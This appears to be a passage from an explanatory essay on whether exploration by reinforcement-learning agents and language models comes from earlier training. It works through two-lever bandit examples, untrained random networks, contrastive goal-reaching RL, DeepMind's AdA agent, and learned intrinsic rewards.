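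An agent's exploration is often independent of reward at the moment it acts. On its first pull of a slot machine, an agent with fixed weights has not yet seen a reward, and NoRML's agents collected all their data on a new task without any reward. Later choices usually depend on reward. For example, the performance of Wang and colleagues' slot-machine agents fell to chance when they couldn't see their rewards.

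Agents can also learn to explore without an objective that specifically rewards exploration. Duan and colleagues rewarded their network only for coins, and Rentschler and Roberts use "emergent" in much the same sense. They conclude that exploration doesn't need its own objective, which doesn't mean that it needs no objective at all. DREAM and the models that Ye and colleagues trained to explore are not examples, because they received an exploration bonus during training.

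Such exploration can be partly independent of the particular tasks used in training. LaMer's gains carried over to household chores it had not practised, and an agent called AdA explores simulated worlds it has never seen. In both cases, the new tasks were similar in kind to the training tasks.

In the broadest sense, exploration is independent of earlier objectives only if it depends on no earlier optimisation at all. Exploration by an agent that acts with fixed, learned weights is not independent in this sense. A program that solves the Bayes-adaptive problem from scratch can explore without earlier optimisation, and it tries the right lever because it has just calculated that doing so earns more. But that program pursues an objective as it acts, so it doesn't show that exploration can happen without one.

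### The amortisation argument

The case against independence from earlier optimisation runs as follows:

1. Once training ends, the weights determine how the agent responds to each history.
2. Optimisation set the weights.
3. Changing the training conditions installs or removes exploration.
4. So the exploration derives from training.

The claim that the weights determine the response is true almost by definition, and *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* starts from the same fact about language models. But it does not show that the response was stored during training, because fixed weights can hold either a list of answers or a method for working them out. If a network has learned to add, its weights determine its answer to 417 + 385, although nobody stored that sum.

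Optimisation only partly determines a trained network's weights. Training starts from random weights, and chance may decide between two policies that receive the same reward. Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024), in *A Single Goal is All You Need*, trained simulated robot arms to move a block from one bin to another. In one training run, the arm learned to push the block against the wall and flick it across, while in another it learned to lift the block and drop it gently. Both runs had the same objective, so the objective explains why the arms moved the block but not why they moved it differently. Similarly, a trained network's preference between two equally good levers may come from its random starting weights.

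The best evidence that training conditions produce or remove exploration comes from experiments that changed one condition and observed the agents' behavior. Norman and Clune's RL² agents explored once the guaranteed lever stopped giving reward, and Ye and colleagues' models found less after training on tasks alone. Rentschler and Roberts's ablations are weaker evidence because they mainly measured reward.

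These experiments show that training contributed to the exploration, but it need not be the only cause. When Liu and colleagues kept their objective but changed the design of one network, the agents no longer explored effectively. By the same reasoning, the exploration also derives from the network's design. The argument is sound for agents with learned, fixed weights if "derives from training" means only that the behaviour would not occur without the training.

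### Origin, function and fresh plans

Exploration that came from earlier training can still be real, because a behaviour's origin doesn't determine what it does now. An agent whose preference for the informative lever fades as fewer pulls remain is exploring, whatever its history. The three-row table described earlier still tries the right lever in a one-pull game, where the information is useless. That pull has the same origin as it would in a longer game, but it no longer serves as exploration.

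A second objection is that an agent may plan afresh for a new goal. Suppose someone tells a language model that one of six sealed boxes contains a heavy blue token worth ten coins, and that the model may open only one box. No training task rewarded the model for finding blue tokens. If the model decides to weigh the boxes first, its ability to see that weighing would help came from training, but the decision is new. This exploration would not be amortised, though it would still depend on training. The claim that exploration is stored from earlier objectives is therefore stronger than the claim that it derives from training, and needs separate evidence.

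Language models also learn mostly from pretraining, which optimises the weights to predict the next token of existing text, without any reward. They may still learn to explore this way, because people write about trying things in laboratory notes, bug reports and accounts of games. A network that learns to predict such records can pick up the behaviour they describe, as in Algorithm Distillation. The exploration then originally came from the writers' objectives. For these models, it is therefore more accurate to say that exploration comes from earlier optimisation than that it always comes from earlier reward.

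Pretraining also makes exploration harder to recognise. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* warns that improvement that comes from a model's prior knowledge can be mistaken for learning during the episode. For example, a model that goes straight to the drawer with the key may have worked out where to look, or it may have read about many games where keys are in drawers.

### Changing the odds

A small change to the two-lever machine helps to separate stored exploration from fresh planning. Suppose an agent has trained on five-pull games in which the right lever is good on three machines in ten. Trying that lever first earns an average of

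0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 0.5 × 4 = 2.9

coins, compared with 2.5 for pulling only the left lever. If the right lever is good on just one machine in ten, trying it earns

0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 4 = 2.3

so the agent should leave it alone. The experimenter tells the agent about the new odds before its first pull and gives it no chance to practise. A planner will stop trying the right lever. An agent with a stored habit will carry on, and lose 0.2 coins per game.

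If an agent keeps exploring after being told the odds, that is informative only if it could understand the message. Wang and colleagues' slot-machine network had no input for a sentence about odds, so it would have kept exploring whether or not it could plan with the right beliefs. Even an agent that reads English has to connect the sentence with the lever.

The experimenter can check this by making the first four pulls on the left lever, then telling the agent either that the right lever is good on eight machines in ten or that it is good on one in ten. With one pull left, the agent gains nothing from information, so the right lever is better in the first case, at 0.8 coins against 0.5, and worse in the second. An agent that chooses correctly both times has understood the odds and can act on them. If it still tries the right lever at the start of a five-pull game after hearing "one in ten",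 its exploration is a habit that the new information does not control. The knowing-doing gap that Schmied and colleagues found in Gemma 2 makes it plausible that an agent could understand the odds and still explore out of habit.

An agent that does stop may not be planning either. If the designer announced the odds in every training game, the network could have stored a rule such as "leave the right lever alone if the odds are below one in six", which is the break-even point for five pulls. With T pulls and a left lever that pays half a coin, the break-even point is

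p = 1 / (T + 1)

so the experimenter should also change the length of the game. With 20 pulls, the right lever is worth trying even at one in ten, for 10.55 coins compared with 10. The table shows what four agents would do on their first pull, assuming that each knows how many pulls it has.

| Agent | Told 3 in 10, five pulls | Told 1 in 10, five pulls | Told 1 in 10, twenty pulls |
|---|---|---|---|
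| Planner that understands the message | Tries right | Stays left | Tries right |
| Planner that cannot read the message | Tries right | Tries right | Tries right |
| Stored habit | Tries right | Tries right | Tries right |
| Stored cut-off at one in six | Tries right | Stays left | Stays left |

The comprehension check matters because the middle two rows are identical. A further test would be to cut the left lever's payment to 0.2 coins, which makes the right lever worth trying at one in ten even with five pulls, for an expected 1.22 coins compared with 1. An agent that got all these cases right without practising them would have to be working out the value of information in some form. None of the experiments described so far changed the odds by message alone, so we don't know whether most of these agents explore out of habit or because they plan to.

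### A network that nobody has trained

If a fixed network's exploration comes from optimisation, a network with random weights should not explore. Such networks do move around in an orderly way, as Adamczyk (2025), in *Exploration Behavior of Untrained Policies*, shows. In the simplest case, the network takes the agent's position as input and outputs its next move. The output changes only gradually with position, so nearby positions lead to nearly the same move and the agent travels in an almost straight line. If its first move is c, then under some simplifying assumptions its distance after t steps from the point c·t along that line is at most

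½ · δ · Lₐ · L_π · t²

Here δ is the longest possible step, L_π is how quickly the network's output can change with position, and Lₐ is how strongly a move affects where the agent ends up. For example, with δ = 0.1, Lₐ = 1, L_π = 0.1 and a first move of 0.1, the agent travels about 0.4 units in four steps and ends up at most 0.08 units from where a straight line would have taken it. This limit grows with the square of the time, so the path can bend later.

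Such an agent has no memory, so it takes the same path again if someone puts it back at the start. It still leaves its starting point faster than an agent that picks every move at random, and it would look curious if judged by the number of squares it visits. When Adamczyk added a barrier with a narrow hallway through it, the agent often missed the opening. Drawing a new random network at every step made the agent wander, and it got through slowly. Keeping one network for the first stretch and then redrawing at every step worked better.

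The untrained network therefore reaches new places without exploring. This wandering can still affect what the network later learns, because it determines the first training data.

Chance could also produce the right behaviour. The table that plays the two-lever machine well has three rows with two possible entries each, so one random table in eight is identical to it. Nobody could tell such a table from the trained one by watching it play. The only difference is that the trained table has "right" in its first row because trying the right lever led to more coins, while the random table has it by chance.

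This matters for the definition of exploration, which requires that an action's outcome be part of the reason for choosing it. A planner's reason lies in the calculation it has just made. A lookup table does not weigh reasons as it acts, so if it explores at all, the reason must lie in its training. Luck is not a serious explanation for the table's entries in long games, since a hundred-pull game with two noisy levers needs millions of rows.

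### Exploring on the way to a goal

Liu and colleagues' robot arms are a harder case because they explored without any earlier training. The agent receives one observation of its goal state, such as the block in the left-hand bin, and tries to reach that state in every episode. It gets no rewards, demonstrations or easier goals.

An agent acting at random never succeeded at any of the robot tasks in 600,000 episodes of each. With the new method, the arms first put a lid on a box after an average of 3,197 episodes, moved the block to its goal after 9,329 and inserted a peg after 15,895. Long before that, they had learned to move the hand, then push the object, then pick it up. As they began to reach the goal reliably, they moved the object to fewer new positions.

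The method, contrastive reinforcement learning, learns one list of numbers, φ(s, a), for taking action a in state s, and another, ψ(s′), for a possible later state s′. Training raises the product φ(s, a) · ψ(s′) if s′ followed, and lowers it if s′ was drawn from elsewhere in the records. The policy then favours actions for which φ(s, a) · ψ(goal) is high. The method does not appear to reward novelty, and Liu and colleagues said they did not clearly understand why the agents explored. Their main clue was that exploration became ineffective when they replaced the product of the two lists with a single network.

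Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, found an implicit reward. If φ(s, a) matches the average ψ of the states that follow, then choosing actions by φ(s, a) · ψ(goal) amounts to maximising the discounted sum of

ψ(s) · ψ(goal)

over the states the agent visits. In other words, the agent seeks states that resemble the goal, according to what it has learned so far.

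At the start, all states have nearly the same ψ, so they all resemble the goal. Training then teaches the agent which states follow which. Features shared by all the visited states, including their resemblance to the goal, don't help with this, so training removes them. The agent then moves on from the states it has searched without success to states that still resemble the goal. Once it reaches the goal, training makes the states along the successful path more similar to the goal, and the agent keeps to that path.

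Experiments that altered ψ support this account. In a maze with four rooms, the researchers gave a patch of one room the same ψ as the goal. The agent often detoured through the patch, even on its way to the real goal. When they gave a whole room the opposite ψ, the agent avoided it. Effective exploration also didn't require a neural network, since a lookup table with one vector for each state explored effectively on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. A table with a separate number for each pair of states needed about 100 times as much experience, so the researchers attribute the exploration to the shared vectors.

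Some details remain uncertain. The explanation assumes vectors of fixed length, but Liu and colleagues did not fix the length in their original version. The two papers also report different behavior when the agent can't reach its goal. In Liu and colleagues' maze, the agent seemed to head for the impossible goal, got stuck and left a fair number of states unvisited, while in Bastankhah and colleagues' test with an imaginary goal, it worked its way through the rooms.

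Bastankhah and colleagues compare the method with R-MAX, an older algorithm that assumes every unknown state gives the maximum reward until experience shows otherwise. Contrastive exploration is thus also optimistic about the unknown, because it starts with nearly identical vectors. It is a borderline case of exploration in the strict sense, since the agent goes to a new place because it resembles the goal rather than to learn from the visit.

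The policy's training also includes a term that favours random choices. That term alone can't explain the result, because Soft Actor-Critic, a standard method with a similar term, rarely reached these goals even with a reward designed to guide it.

Here, "without rewards" means that nobody supplies a reward, although Liu and colleagues point out that, when states are discrete, their objective is equivalent to a reward of 1 for being at the goal. The exploration is independent of earlier optimisation and of any explicit exploration objective, but it depends on optimisation that continues while the agent acts. If someone froze the weights halfway through, the agent would no longer become less likely to revisit places it had searched without success, and it should keep returning to them. So exploration without a bonus does not always come from earlier training. The amortisation argument still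 holds because it concerns only agents whose weights are fixed.

### New worlds and more attempts

AdA (Adaptive Agent) shows how far exploration learned in training can carry over. Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, trained it at DeepMind by meta-reinforcement learning in XLand, a simulated 3D world with more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. Rules that may be hidden from the agent determine what happens when objects meet. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might both disappear when they come near each other, leaving a purple cube. The agent gets several attempts at each task and keeps its memory between them.

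The researchers tested AdA with fixed weights on 1,000 tasks that it had not trained on, and it did better with more attempts on over 80% of them. In a hand-designed task where combining the wrong objects makes them disappear, AdA tried different combinations in early attempts, then collected the correct objects more efficiently once it had found the right combination. This pattern is better evidence of exploration than a rising score alone, though the researchers did not check whether AdA chooses the more informative of two equally good actions.

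Most of the test tasks came from the same generator as the training tasks, so they posed the same kind of problem in new worlds with new rules. People could solve a hand-designed task that required using one object as a tool to move another, but AdA couldn't. Such situations are extremely rare in XLand.

AdA's performance also depended on how many attempts it had at each task in training. After training with one to six attempts per task, it still improved when given up to 13, but not beyond that. When the researchers raised the training maximum to 24 and lengthened the memory to match, the agent kept improving over much longer runs, some lasting more than half an hour. Adding attempts in training helped even without the longer memory, but lengthening the memory alone did not help, so the original limit was not only due to forgetting.

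A planner that knew it had 30 attempts would not need to have practised with 30. But the caution about messages also applies here, because AdA's input includes information about the current attempt, and AdA never got past the sixth attempt in training. Its failure to keep improving doesn't show whether it could have planned for a longer game if it had understood how long the game was.

AdA scored higher on unfamiliar tasks when it was trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks instead of 200 million, and the gain was greater for the larger of two models. An agent's independence from particular training tasks therefore comes partly from the training itself.

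### Learned rewards and the evolution of curiosity

Training can also store exploration in a reward function instead of a policy. Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, did this with two nested learning processes. The inner process is an agent's "lifetime", which lasts many episodes. The agent starts with a random policy and learns only from an artificial reward, which a separate network calculates from everything that has happened in that lifetime. The outer process adjusts the weights η of the reward network to maximise

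J(η) = average total task reward over a lifetime

where the average covers different tasks and different starting policies. Only the reward network carries over from one lifetime to the next.

In a set of empty rooms with one hidden goal, the learned reward encouraged agents to visit new places until they found the goal, and then to return to it. Two hand-designed curiosity bonuses kept encouraging exploration even after agents had found the goal, which interfered with returning to it.

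Another environment contained three objects whose values changed from one lifetime to the next. Object A was worth between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5. All three values were uncertain, but B could never be worth more than C, so learning B's value was useless. The learned reward led agents to try A and C, return to whichever was better, and avoid B throughout. A bonus for uncertainty alone would have encouraged them to investigate B too.

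An observer who saw only one lifetime would correctly conclude that a curiosity bonus drove the agent. But the reward network learned that bonus from an outer objective that counted only task reward. Changing that objective also changed what the network learned. When the researchers counted reward only within each episode, agents did worse in three of the four environments, including the one with the three objects.

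The stored reward could also be specific to its training. In a version where the payoffs of A and C swapped every 250 episodes, the network began to penalise the current favourite a few episodes before the swap. This helped agents adapt quickly, but the penalty would presumably come at the wrong time if the swaps followed a different schedule.

Storing exploration in a reward makes it less dependent on some details of training than storing it in a policy. Zheng and colleagues reversed the controls, so that left became right and up became down. New agents still learned well from the stored reward, which depended on where they went and not on which actions they took, while policies trained with RL² or MAML did badly. The reward also worked for agents that used a different learning algorithm. However, this approach is slower because each agent has to learn from the reward before it behaves well,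 and RL² did better when the controls stayed the same.

The general scheme comes from *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009), which draws on evolution. Animals generate their reward signals internally, and natural selection shaped what they find rewarding. In the scheme, the outer objective is a measure of fitness, comparable to reproductive success. The best reward function is the one that makes learners fittest across a range of environments, and it may reward things that contribute to fitness only indirectly. According to Zheng and colleagues, an exhaustive search of possible rewards in the 2009 experiments found only simple ones, such as a preference for certain objects.

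On this account, an animal's curiosity, like a trained network's, comes from earlier optimisation. The animal investigates things that bring no immediate benefit because a tendency to do so helped its ancestors to reproduce. The same would be true of human curiosity. The experiments show that selecting for task reward can produce curiosity in simple artificial agents, which makes the evolutionary account more plausible but is not evidence of what happened in animals.

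If natural selection counts as optimisation, almost everything that explores reliably depends on earlier optimisation, so pointing out this dependence in an AI agent reveals little about that agent. A person who learns that the right-hand lever is good on only one machine in ten can leave it alone, whatever evolution favoured. Whether a particular network can do the same depends on what it stored during training.
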